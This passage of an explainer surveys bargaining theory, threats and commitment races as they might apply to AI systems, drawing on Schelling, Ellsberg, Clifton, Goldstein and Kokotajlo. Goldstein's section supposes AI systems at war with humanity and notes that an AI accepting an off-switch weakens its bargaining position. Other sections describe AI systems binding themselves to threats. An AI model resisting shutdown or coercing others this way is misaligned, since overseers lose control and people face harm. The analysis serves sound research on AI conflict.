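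Both players have a reasonable case. Player 1 can point out that an equal split would have been the obvious answer if it could use all 10 units, and that its limit of 6 rules out only deals that nobody was going to choose. Player 2 can reply that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player 62.5% of its best possible outcome, whereas an equal split gives player 1 about 83% and player 2 only 50%. If each insists on the solution that favours it, player 1 demands 5 units and player 2 demands 6.25. These demands total 11.25, more than the 10 units available, so both get nothing.

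Powell was sceptical of explanations in which rational parties end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, since it is unclear why they would choose it. This objection has less force here, because each party is playing its strategy from a different equilibrium, so their combined strategies do not form one.

Agreeing on a principle may not be enough either. Clifton considers parties that would commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side refuses the split that a bargaining solution selects. This fails if they use different solutions, or if they use the same one but disagree slightly about what each outcome is worth to each side. A longer procedure in which the parties take turns making offers might work better when the differences are small.

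In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning agents fail in this way. They call the failure *normative disagreement*, in which the agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among deals that benefit both. One of their test games was a repeated version of the concert choice that Torges also describes. A's payoff comes first.

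| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two Bach concerts in a row give the highest total payoff, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the highest payoff. A coin toss that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, as the Nash solution requires. There is room for disagreement because the payoffs are asymmetrical. If they were symmetrical, at 3 and 2 for one composer and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss.

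Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, using two learning methods designed to produce cooperation, and then paired them in four games. Two of the games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, have one obvious cooperative outcome, and in these the agents usually cooperated even with partners they had never met. The other two were asymmetrical bargaining games like the one above. In these the agents did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same principle and much worse with partners that followed a different one. In the more complex bargaining game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer outcome for cheating and punished it.

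The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable principles rather than one. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different principle rather than cheating, it picked again from its own set. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common. But an agent willing to follow either of two principles ended up following whichever one an inflexible partner insisted on, so each developer has some reason to make its own agent inflexible.

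These were small programs from 2021, playing simple games in which they knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote both the list of principles and the rule for switching between them. We cannot estimate from this experiment how often a modern language model would fail this way. But it supports Torges's worry about systems from different laboratories, because training each agent to cooperate did not ensure that the agents could cooperate with one another.

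### What changes when a party is an AI system

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's causes of war to a conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out far more powerful systems because they would lose almost nothing by going to war, so the bargaining model explains little about how they would act.

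Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and some weapons that kill people would not damage software. This uncertainty need not lead to disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure. But people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI system could win at all. In the earlier example, people who put their own chance of winning at 100% will demand 90, and an AI system that puts its chance at 30% will demand 20, which leaves no bargaining range.

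Goldstein thinks shifts in power would be a worse problem than they have been in human history. AI systems improve as developers spend more computing power and data on them. Some abilities appear suddenly, and systems that help to build their successors could speed up the process. The most important disputes might also be over power itself. An AI system that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later negotiation, as are people who let the system improve itself. Goldstein's case depends on changes in relative power, so it is weaker if people also gain power from AI systems that remain under their control.

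Goldstein fears that a war, if it broke out, would be hard to limit. He models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited with the help of *focal points*, conspicuous boundaries that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. An AI system may have no civilians or cities for us to spare in return for ours, and its data centres may be inside our cities.

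To address these causes, he suggests that developers could measure capabilities better and limit how fast they grow, and that governments could give AI systems property rights, so that they gain from trade, or even their own territory. Limiting growth would directly reduce the shift in power in Powell's condition, but rival developers would have to keep a promise that each would profit from breaking, which is itself a commitment problem. Granting territory would create a border that both sides could respect, but it would also give resources to a possible opponent.

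Bargaining between two AI systems would be different, but the theory supports only informed guesses about how. Copies of the same model would probably interpret the same evidence in the same way, which would remove one source of disagreement about the odds. AI systems might also be able to disclose private information in a form the other side can check, which governments have rarely managed. They might find it easier to agree on what not to attack than people and machines would, because both sides have data centres.

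Shifts in power, however, could be as sharp between two AI systems as between AI systems and people. A company that will have a much better model in three months is a rising power, and a competitor's system with this information has a reason to act before then. Better information would also do little to resolve disagreements over fairness, since the two players dividing 10 units knew everything about each other and still failed to agree.

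The ability to make binding commitments would help most with preventive war. If A could fix in advance what its stronger successor will accept, B could rely on A's promise of 40 and would have no reason to attack. But A could also use this ability to lock in an excessive demand, as the two companies' systems did with their successors.

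## When do threats work, and why are they ever carried out?

A party that can commit in advance to a demand can also commit to a punishment. If a threatener can't do this, its threat should fail when both parties are rational and meet only once. Clifton explains why with a small game in which a threatener demands resources from a target and says it will harm the target if the target refuses.

| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets |
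|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −10 | −2 |

Suppose also that both get 0 if the threatener backs down after a refusal. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it refuses, and the threatener gains nothing by making the threat.

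The game still has a Nash equilibrium in which the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target gives in. The threatener loses nothing by planning this, because the target never refuses. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that begins at a decision, including parts the players never reach. After a refusal, the only decision left is whether to punish, and punishing is the worse choice for the threatener, so the threat is empty.

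The argument assumes that the threatener can still choose after the refusal. If it has bound itself beforehand, it can't. Let *p* be the probability, in the target's view, that the threatener will carry out the threat. Refusing then gives the target −10*p* on average and giving in gives it −5, so it should give in if *p* is more than 50%. Let *q* be the probability, in the threatener's view, that the target will give in. A threatener that is bound to punish a refusal expects

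5*q* − 2(1 − *q*),

which is positive if *q* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. It can therefore gain on average from a threat that it expects to fail more often than not.

### Making a threat believable

This way of reasoning about threats owes much to a lecture the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Since punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, the threatener has to make punishment plausible enough to change the victim's choice. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), from the same lecture series, defines a party's *critical risk* as the probability at which it would switch its choice. The target's critical risk in Clifton's game is 50%.

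Ellsberg describes four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, as an AI system might by handing the negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions. It can put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down. In Clifton's game, any forfeit above 2 is enough, because backing down would then leave the threatener worse off than punishing. It can leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener. Finally, it can appear irrational or actually be irrational. Ellsberg's example of actual irrationality is Hitler.

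A threat can work even if the target isn't certain it will be carried out. Part of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) covers strategies with a random element, including randomised threats. Suppose the threatener in Clifton's game sets up a device that punishes a refusal with 60% probability. That is above the target's critical risk, so a target that believes in the device gives in. The threatener now loses only 1.2 on average from a refusal, so the threat is worth making if the chance of concession is above about 19%, compared with 29% before.

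A threatener who expects to meet other targets can rely on reputation instead of a commitment device. Punishing a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 today, but a concession from a later target raises it by 5. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of one such concession by more than 40 percentage points. A blackmailer who publishes a secret after the victim refuses to pay may be doing so to persuade later victims to pay.

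People also punish when they have nothing to gain. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects 1 unit out of 10 gives up that unit to deprive the other player of 9. Clifton points out that this is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game, and people typically reject very unfair splits. AI systems that learn from people, or that train among other agents, might acquire a similar disposition. It would make their threats more credible, but they would also carry out threats that a purely calculating system would drop.

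A threat must also include a believable promise that the threatener will leave the target alone if it gives in. If the target expects the threatener to repeat the demand once, it will lose 10 by giving in both times, as much as it would lose from the punishment. If a threatener can bind itself to punish but not to stop making demands, its targets may see no point in giving in.

### How threats go wrong

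Carrying out a threat after the target has refused can no longer change the target's decision. The punishment happens because of something the threatener arranged earlier, and misjudgement by either side can lead to it.

Suppose the threatener thinks the target is 60% likely to give in, so it expects to gain 2.2 by binding itself to the threat. The target has seen many bluffs and thinks there is only a 30% chance of punishment. It expects to lose 3 by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it refuses. The commitment turns out to be real, and the target loses 10 while the threatener loses 2. Both acted sensibly given their beliefs, but both would have been better off if the threatener had never made the threat.

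The threatener can also be wrong about what the target values. If the target would lose 4 from the punishment instead of 10, even certain punishment is better for it than losing 5 by conceding. As with losses from war, the target can't prove this just by saying so.

Threats can be carried out even when neither party is mistaken about the facts. Clifton notes that when making a threat commits the threatener to punish refusal, the parties may play for different equilibria, as in Chicken. The threatener plays for the equilibrium in which the target gives in, while the target plays for the one in which it would refuse and so faces no threat. The threatener then makes the threat, the target refuses, and the punishment is carried out.

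Ellsberg gives further reasons why deterrence could fail even when American planners calculated that the Soviet Union had no reason to attack. The planners' estimates could be badly wrong, or the facts could later change. Soviet leaders might also act on impulse, or their subordinates might act without authority. He therefore recommends a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of attacking, so that waiting would still be better despite a moderate error or change. This advice applies to threats generally, because a threatener has little room for error if complying with its demand would be almost as bad for the target as the punishment.

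### Weapons that nobody hopes to use

A threat can benefit the party making it even if nobody states it. In 1953 John Nash published a model in which two parties first choose what each will do if they fail to agree. Those choices are binding and together fix the disagreement point. The parties then settle on the agreement that the Nash solution selects, so they never carry out the threats.

Let two parties divide 10 units, with nothing for either if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose B acquires a weapon that would cost A 4 and B itself 1 if talks failed. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−4, −1), and the Nash solution maximises

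(*V*A + 4) × (*V*B + 1), with *V*A + *V*B = 10.

The product is greatest when both brackets equal 7.5, so A gets 3.5 and B gets 6.5. In general, A's share is 5 + (*d*A − *d*B)/2, where *d*A and *d*B are the parties' payoffs from disagreement. B can increase its share by making disagreement worse for itself if it makes disagreement even worse for A.

A can respond by building an identical weapon. If talks fail, each party now loses 4 from the other's weapon and 1 from using its own, so the disagreement point is (−5, −5) and the split returns to 5 each. Suppose building a weapon reduces the builder's payoff by 1. The net payoffs are then as follows, with A's first.

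| | B has no weapon | B builds one |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no weapon** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| **A builds one** | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both build and each gets 4 instead of 5. Building also makes failure much worse, although neither plans to fail.

Nash's model leaves out that danger because the parties in it always agree. B might still accept the danger for a better share. Suppose that A is unarmed, agreement was certain before B had its weapon, and having the weapon creates some risk that talks will collapse. Leaving aside the cost of building the weapon, B gains as long as the risk is below 20%. At exactly 20%, B gets 6.5 four times out of five and −1 the rest of the time, which averages 5, the same as B would get without the weapon. A would bear most of the harm if talks collapsed.

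Some weapons also give the other side a reason to attack first. Ellsberg analysed this by comparing three outcomes for the Soviet Union: no war, striking first and being struck first. If their values are *v*N, *v*F and *v*S, the Soviet critical risk is

(*v*N − *v*F) / (*v*N − *v*S).

Suppose the Soviet Union valued peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100. It would then strike if it thought an American attack was more than 40% likely. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. They would do a lot of damage in an American first strike, but the Soviet Union could destroy most of them by attacking first. If they lowered the value of being struck first to −200 without changing the other two, the critical risk would fall from 40% to 20%. The missiles would add to American power but also make a Soviet attack more likely. Ellsberg preferred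 weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because they reduced the advantage of striking first.

### Never giving in

If threats succeed because targets give in, a target could adopt a policy of always refusing. In Clifton's game, this works against a threatener that predicts it. The threatener would lose 2 by threatening and nothing by staying quiet, so it stays quiet, and the target keeps the 5 it would otherwise have given up. Refusing more than five times in seven is enough to make the threat unprofitable, provided the threatener knows how often the target refuses.

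A threatener may still threaten a target whose policy is to refuse. It may not know of the policy, may wrongly believe that the target will give in, or may have committed itself to the threat before it learned of the policy. It may also be indifferent to what it loses by punishing, because it wants to impress other targets or because the loss is tiny. If it loses 0.01 instead of 2, the threat is worth making when the chance of concession is above 0.2%, so the target would have to refuse nearly every time to deter it.

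Whether a target should adopt a policy of always refusing depends on how many threateners the policy deters. Some threateners, *opportunists*, threaten only if they expect a concession. Others, the *undeterred*, threaten and punish regardless. A target that always gives in loses 5 to each threatener of either kind. A target that always refuses, and is known to, loses nothing to opportunists and 10 to each undeterred threatener. With these numbers, it should refuse if it expects to meet more opportunists than undeterred threateners.

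Whether the target should refuse also depends on the size of the punishment. If the target loses 1,000 instead of 10 when a threat is carried out, and the demand is still for 5, refusing is better only if opportunists outnumber undeterred threateners by more than 199 to 1. A policy of refusal that makes sense against petty extortion could therefore be disastrous against a threat of mass killing, unless the target is almost sure that the policy will deter everyone able to make such a threat.

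If the target improves its policy by refusing opportunists and giving in to threateners that really are undeterred, opportunists have a reason to look undeterred or become so. Ellsberg's four techniques are ways of doing that. The target also has trouble making its own refusals credible. When a threatener is visibly bound to punish, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it will be tempted to abandon its policy. It can bind itself to refuse, but this helps only if the threatener finds out in time, which gives each side a reason to commit first. Clifton also discusses having the target adopt an extra goal that threateners can aim at without harming what it really values.

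We seem to have no good estimate of how often AI systems would face undeterred threateners. Clifton suggests case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to measure what makes victims vulnerable and what threateners lose by making threats, but doubts how much the findings would apply to powerful AI systems.

### Threat or hard bargain?

A system with a policy of refusing threats has to be able to recognise them. Suppose A's company supplies electricity to a data centre that B's company uses, and A announces that it will cut off the supply unless B gives up some of its computing capacity. If the baseline is continued supply, A is threatening to make B worse off, but if the baseline is a world in which A never supplied electricity, A is offering something valuable at a high price. B's payoffs from accepting and refusing are the same under either baseline.

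In an essay on coercion, Mueller (2022) explains why the line between threats and offers is hard to draw. The coercer needs compliance to look better than resistance, which it can achieve by making resistance worse or compliance more attractive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* goes further and treats extortion as having the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. If the victim gives in to avoid the harm, both sides are better off than if the threatener had inflicted it. The two differ in other ways, such as the signal that giving in sends to other potential threateners.

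One could try to identify threats by how much the threatener would lose by carrying them out, since a threatener that would gain from the act might do it anyway. But a comment on *Duller blackmail definitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that carrying out the coercive threats people condemn often loses the threatener little. A blackmailer loses very little by publishing an embarrassing photograph, whereas customers lawfully threaten to take their business elsewhere even though switching suppliers can be expensive.

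A more promising baseline is what a party would do if it could not influence the other side's decision. If A would have cut off the electricity anyway, because another customer pays more, its announcement is a warning or an ordinary offer. If A would cut it off only to put pressure on B, the announcement is a threat. This baseline matches many people's intuitions and identifies the cases in which a policy of refusal could change A's behaviour. But it requires B to know what A would have done in a situation that never arose, and A has an incentive to claim that it would have cut off the supply regardless.

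Two systems that refuse all threats can still end up in conflict if they disagree about what counts as a threat. Suppose that in Chicken, one driver announces that it will go straight, and the other replies that it will crash unless they toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each regards its own position as fair and the other's as a threat, so neither yields and they crash. A developer that trained its system never to give in to threats would also have to teach it what counts as one, and a rival developer might teach its system something different.

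### Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

Another approach is to look for a rule for dividing gains that makes the ability to hurt others worthless. A LessWrong contributor proposed one such rule, the *ROSE value*, for games in which players can pay each other. Suppose B can do one of three things, while A can only pay B.

| B's choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Work for itself | 0 | 40 |
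| Help A | 70 | 30 |
| Attack A | −100 | 39 |

Helping gives the two players the highest total, 100, but they still have to settle how much A should pay B for it. An older rule, the *CoCo value*, starts from what would happen if B tried to maximise its own payoff minus A's, then splits the gain from cooperation equally. In that case B would attack, leaving a total of −61. Cooperation improves on that by 161, so each player gets 80.5 more than it would from the attack, and A ends with −19.5 and B with 119.5. If B had no way to attack, the same rule would give A 30 and B 70, so B gains 49.5 from being able to make an attack that it never carries out.

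Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough that helping is as good for B as the option B would choose for its own benefit. B would get 40 by working for itself, so A pays B 10 and keeps 60. The possibility of an attack doesn't change this payment, even if A would lose 1,000 from it, because B would also lose by attacking.

When both players have several actions, the rule averages over which of them moves first. Let *M* be the highest total the players can reach together. Let *S*A be the most that A could keep if it moved first and paid B only what B could get by responding selfishly, and define *S*B in the same way. A's ROSE value is then

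*M*/2 + (*S*A − *S*B)/2.

In the example this is 50 + (60 − 40)/2 = 60. For games in which A can only pay, the contributor proved that only this rule meets five conditions. Each player must get at least what it could secure alone, and the players must not waste anything. The result must not change when a player gains a duplicate of an existing action, or a way to destroy the other's payoff at no loss to itself. Finally, B must never lose by gaining new options. The contributor had no equally satisfying proof for games in which both players can act.

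The rule's drawback is that B gets nothing from the 60 units its help adds. Readers of the proposal objected that a baker who had already baked a loaf would get about a cent for it. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, but not every seller can do that.

The rule also resists only some threats. If attacking A gave B 50 instead of 39, A would have to pay B 20 to help, and B would end with 50. B's reward then depends on how much B would gain from the attack rather than on how badly it would hurt A. Some readers thought this was fair, since B is giving up an option it really wants to take. A harder case is a player that announces a policy, such as attacking unless the other pays. This is hard to distinguish mathematically from a policy of helping if the other pays, so the baseline problem returns.

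Both parties would also have to accept the rule, and B would do better under the CoCo value. A related proposal on LessWrong is for parties that disagree about what is fair. A party that thinks 100 each is fair would also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or 96 and 98, but never a deal that gives the other side more than 100. Its opponent then can't profit by claiming a more selfish idea of fairness, and two parties whose ideas differ only slightly can still reach a deal at a small loss to both. An opponent that has already bound itself to demand more than 100 gets no deal, and if it has also bound itself to punish a refusal, it carries out the punishment.

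## What is a commitment race, and can it be avoided?

Once a party has bound itself to a demand, the others can only accept it or go without a deal, so each party would like to bind itself first. The result is a commitment race, in which they may all bind themselves too early and to incompatible demands.

Most of the logic of commitment races is already in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller hears of it before making a similar commitment to, say, $19,000. The seller could also defeat the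 bet by paying the third party to cancel it.

Schelling then imagines a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible offers, and there is no sale.

The two AI systems in DiGiovanni's example, whose successors each demand 60%, are in the same position as those letter writers because neither can immediately verify what the other has done. If either system saw the other's commitment before making its own, it would do better to accept 40% than to get nothing.

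Schelling points out that a party has an advantage if everyone knows that messages can't reach it, because a commitment it hasn't heard about can't deter it. An AI system might therefore prefer not to look at what its rival has done until it has made its own commitment.

### Why AI systems might commit too early

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in such races. The argument starts with an agent that chooses actions only by their expected consequences. It doesn't care whether somebody deliberately made its options bad. If a rival has credibly committed to harming it if it doesn't give in, and giving in would hurt less, it gives in, unless a reputation for doing so would hurt it more later.

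Such an agent also makes threats whenever it expects to gain from them. Among such agents, those that commit early can largely control those that commit later. Each agent can work this out, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have done. It also wants to commit before it has thought hard about what they might do, because thinking could reveal a commitment it would have to yield to. The first commitments may therefore come from agents that still know little about each other or about bargaining.

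"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, rather than to dates. Suppose A is built years before B, but A works out what systems like B will commit to before choosing its own commitment. B has in effect moved first, because A's choice depends on B's and not the other way round.

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two systems want to protect themselves from bullying. After a little thought, each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and neither can stop itself from fighting.

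In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that highly capable systems could get caught in a commitment race even if they saw it coming. They would have reason to wait and think, but also reason to hurry, which would push them to commit earlier than is good for them as a group. They might do so while they are still less wise than we are in some respects. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. That threat would have been dangerous if she had been able to bind herself to it.

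Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself by editing its code and prove it had done so more easily than a person could. Its victims might find it harder to retaliate, and it might have less reason to protect its reputation if it doubted it would meet other powerful agents. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

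The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Today's AI models learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about fairness and resisting bullies, and an early demand for most of the resource is unlikely to succeed against a system that would rather fight than accept it. Kokotajlo, who presented his claims as weakly held, has since cited this training as a reason to expect AI systems to handle such conflicts better than people do, though he still considers the risk serious. But systems that learn from people could also learn to give in to threats, as people often do.

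### Do higher stakes make a clash more likely?

Suppose that in Chicken a side gains 1 by holding firm when the other yields, loses 1 by yielding when the other holds firm, and loses *K* in a crash. In the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, each holds firm with probability 1/*K*, or one time in ten if *K* is 10. They crash with probability 1/*K*², so each side's average loss from crashes is *K* × 1/*K*², or 1/*K*.

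| Loss from a crash (*K*) | Chance that each side holds firm | Chance of a crash | Average loss from crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

The first row fits DiGiovanni's example if neither side adds a punishment. Compared with an even split, a successful demand for 60% gains 10 percentage points, giving in to one loses 10, and failing to agree loses 50, five times as much. Larger demands make clashes more likely in this equilibrium. If the systems could demand 90% instead, success would gain 40 points and *K* would be 1.25, so each side would lock in its demand 80% of the time and they would clash 64% of the time.

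In this equilibrium, the average loss falls as crashes become more harmful. Anyone who fears commitment races most when the stakes are highest must therefore expect the parties to miss the equilibrium, through error or a failure to coordinate. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that both sides bind themselves by mistake, whatever the stakes. The average loss from such mistakes is *K*/1,000. When *K* is 10, that is 0.01, a tenth of the loss in the table, but when *K* is 1,000 it is 1, a thousand times the loss in the table.

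By the same formula, a system gains from holding firm only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold firm is below 1/*K*. When *K* is 1,000, it must be more than 99.9% sure that the rival will yield. A system could become that confident if its rival had always yielded to commitments it could see. That confidence would be misplaced if the rival had made its own binding commitment an hour earlier and the system had not yet learned of it.

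Using a more detailed model, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that raising the cost of conflict can make it more or less likely. When the cost is low and striking first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be aggressive. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes each side more cautious, as in Chicken. The calculation with *K* therefore covers only one of these cases, and an arms race between AI systems could start in the other.

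### What economists have found

Economists have built several models of bargainers who bind themselves to incompatible demands. In an early one, published by Vincent Crawford in 1982, both parties announce demands. If these are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. As Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that the parties may fail to agree, and that every equilibrium involves some risk of this when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

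A simplified example shows why weak commitments make disagreement unavoidable. A and B divide 100, and each party's commitment holds with probability *q*. If B demands 50, A can get 50 by demanding the same. If A demands almost everything, it gets nearly 100 when only its own commitment holds, nothing when both hold, and, we assume, 50 when its own fails. That averages about 56 if *q* is 20%, so A gains by being greedy, but only about 44 if *q* is 60%. When commitments rarely hold, an excessive demand is usually harmless to the party making it, so both parties are tempted to make one.

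Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, assume instead that trying to commit has a small cost and may fail for reasons outside the party's control. Suppose again that A and B divide 100. They split it evenly if neither is committed, and get nothing if both have committed to incompatible demands. Paying to commit to 50 is pointless, because a flexible party facing a demand for 50 gets the other 50 anyway. But if one party stays flexible, the other does best by committing to take everything, so the even split is not stable.

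Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly discard any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other party does, then look at which outcomes remain. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two, one party takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If attempts succeed with a probability *q* below 100%, only one outcome remains, and it leads to conflict with probability *q*². That is 25% when half of all attempts succeed and 81% when nine in ten do. Neither party does better by holding back alone. In the simplified example with *q* at 90%, each gets 9.5 on average before costs when both try to commit, but a party that stays flexible while the other tries to commit gets only 5.

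This result is worrying for AI systems because better technology for making commitments would raise *q*. But the example assumes that a party gets nothing whether it surrenders or ends up in conflict. If conflict instead left each party 1,000 worse off than surrender, trying to commit against an opponent doing the same would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of attempts succeeded. Conflict would then occur in fewer than one in 400 negotiations. The model is therefore better evidence that AI systems will often deadlock over ordinary stakes than that they will ruin each other.

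The result also depends on when the parties can commit and for how long. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the clash may be unavoidable if the parties can try to commit only before negotiations begin and cannot be sure of success. A later paper, *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), models commitments that lapse at random and lets uncommitted parties make new ones. The parties still begin with incompatible offers, but they reach a deal once one side's commitment lapses. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse faster. A company that wanted to limit the damage from a bad commitment could therefore give it an expiry date, although this would weaken the commitment.

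A party's demand can also affect how firmly its opponent is committed. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a party loses something by conceding, and a modest demand makes it easier for the opponent to back down. If a demand would leave the opponent with almost nothing, the opponent will hold out. In this model, parties that are familiar with each other agree at once, while strangers may delay agreement as they gradually moderate their demands.

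People do much better than most of these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros in a variant of the ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could simultaneously and irrevocably commit to a minimum share before the proposer made an offer. The theory that Chlaß and Miettinen favour predicts that the proposer will not commit and the responder will demand 10 euros. Instead, both usually committed to about half. By the later rounds they were losing almost none of the available gains, while players of the ordinary ultimatum game were still losing a significant part.

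The experiment shows that a shared idea of fairness can stop people from making incompatible commitments, even when they can't see what each other is doing. But the participants had an obvious point to agree on and several rounds to learn, each with a new partner. Two AI systems dividing something harder to measure than euros might disagree about what counts as an equal share, and if failing to agree were ruinous, they might get only one attempt.

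### Conditional commitments

A system could try to avoid a clash by adding a clause to its commitment. For example, it could demand 60%, but withdraw the demand if it found that its rival had locked in an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts that this would be enough. A system might expect its rival to exploit the clause by making a high demand, and might therefore leave it out.

Suppose that two systems split evenly if both include the clause, and that a system with the clause accepts 40% from a rival without it. The shares are then as follows, with A's first.

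| | B includes the clause | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A includes the clause** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A leaves it out** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with *K* equal to 5. Each system now has an incentive to be the first to show that its commitment has no clause, so the race continues.

A could make its clause harder to exploit by withdrawing its demand only some of the time. If it accepts 40% with a probability below five in six, a rival that leaves out the clause gets less than 50% on average and would have done better to include it. If the whole resource is worth 100 units and a failure to agree also destroys 1,000 units for each side, a 1% chance of refusal is enough to deter the rival. Higher stakes therefore reduce the chance of refusal needed for deterrence in this case, as they do in the equilibrium of Chicken.

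However, this works only if the rival knows A's policy before committing itself. The rival might also have bound itself to punish anyone who refuses its demand, for the same reason that A bound itself to refuse sometimes. If each system could read the other's code before either commitment took effect, they might reach a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium between programs that can read each other. The delay in DiGiovanni's example prevents this.

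### Updateless agents

Some researchers hope a better theory of rational choice would remove the incentive to race. According to *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if another action looks better now.

The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $100, so an ordinary agent refuses and therefore gets nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays without having to commit beforehand.

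The same attitude would help an agent resist threats. Suppose an updateless agent decides that refusing every demand above 50% is the best policy because it will deter most rivals. It still refuses after learning that a particular rival has committed to demanding 60%. A rival that can predict this gains nothing by moving first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of theories, argues that a rational agent therefore need not avoid information, because what it learns cannot force it to yield, and others could punish it for knowing something only by making themselves worse off.

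Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, objects that the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In Chicken with *K* equal to 10, two updateless agents might each begin by thinking there is only a 5% chance that the other will hold firm. By each agent's estimate, holding firm is worth 0.45 and yielding is worth −0.05. Each therefore adopts a policy of holding firm, keeps to it even after learning that its estimate was wrong, and loses 10.

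The agents could instead adopt a policy of learning about each other and responding accordingly. But an agent that yields whenever its rival has committed gives the rival a reason to commit. Soto regards this as a basic trade-off, since using more information helps an agent avoid mistakes but also gives others more influence over what it does. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it must decide in advance which facts may affect its actions, and it may decide badly. Soto's personal judgement is that superintelligent systems have a less than 50% chance of easily coordinating without falling into commitment races, but the objection doesn't depend on that estimate.

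Becoming updateless may be a way to join the race. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, so an agent that fears exploitation has reason to do it as soon as possible. DiGiovanni likewise counts a decision to follow updateless decision theory from now on as a commitment. A more cautious system could put off thinking about its rivals' likely commitments until it understood bargaining better, or leave the decision to later systems. In either case, it would have to trust that its rivals would not gain too much in the meantime.

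### Could a superintelligence simply solve it?

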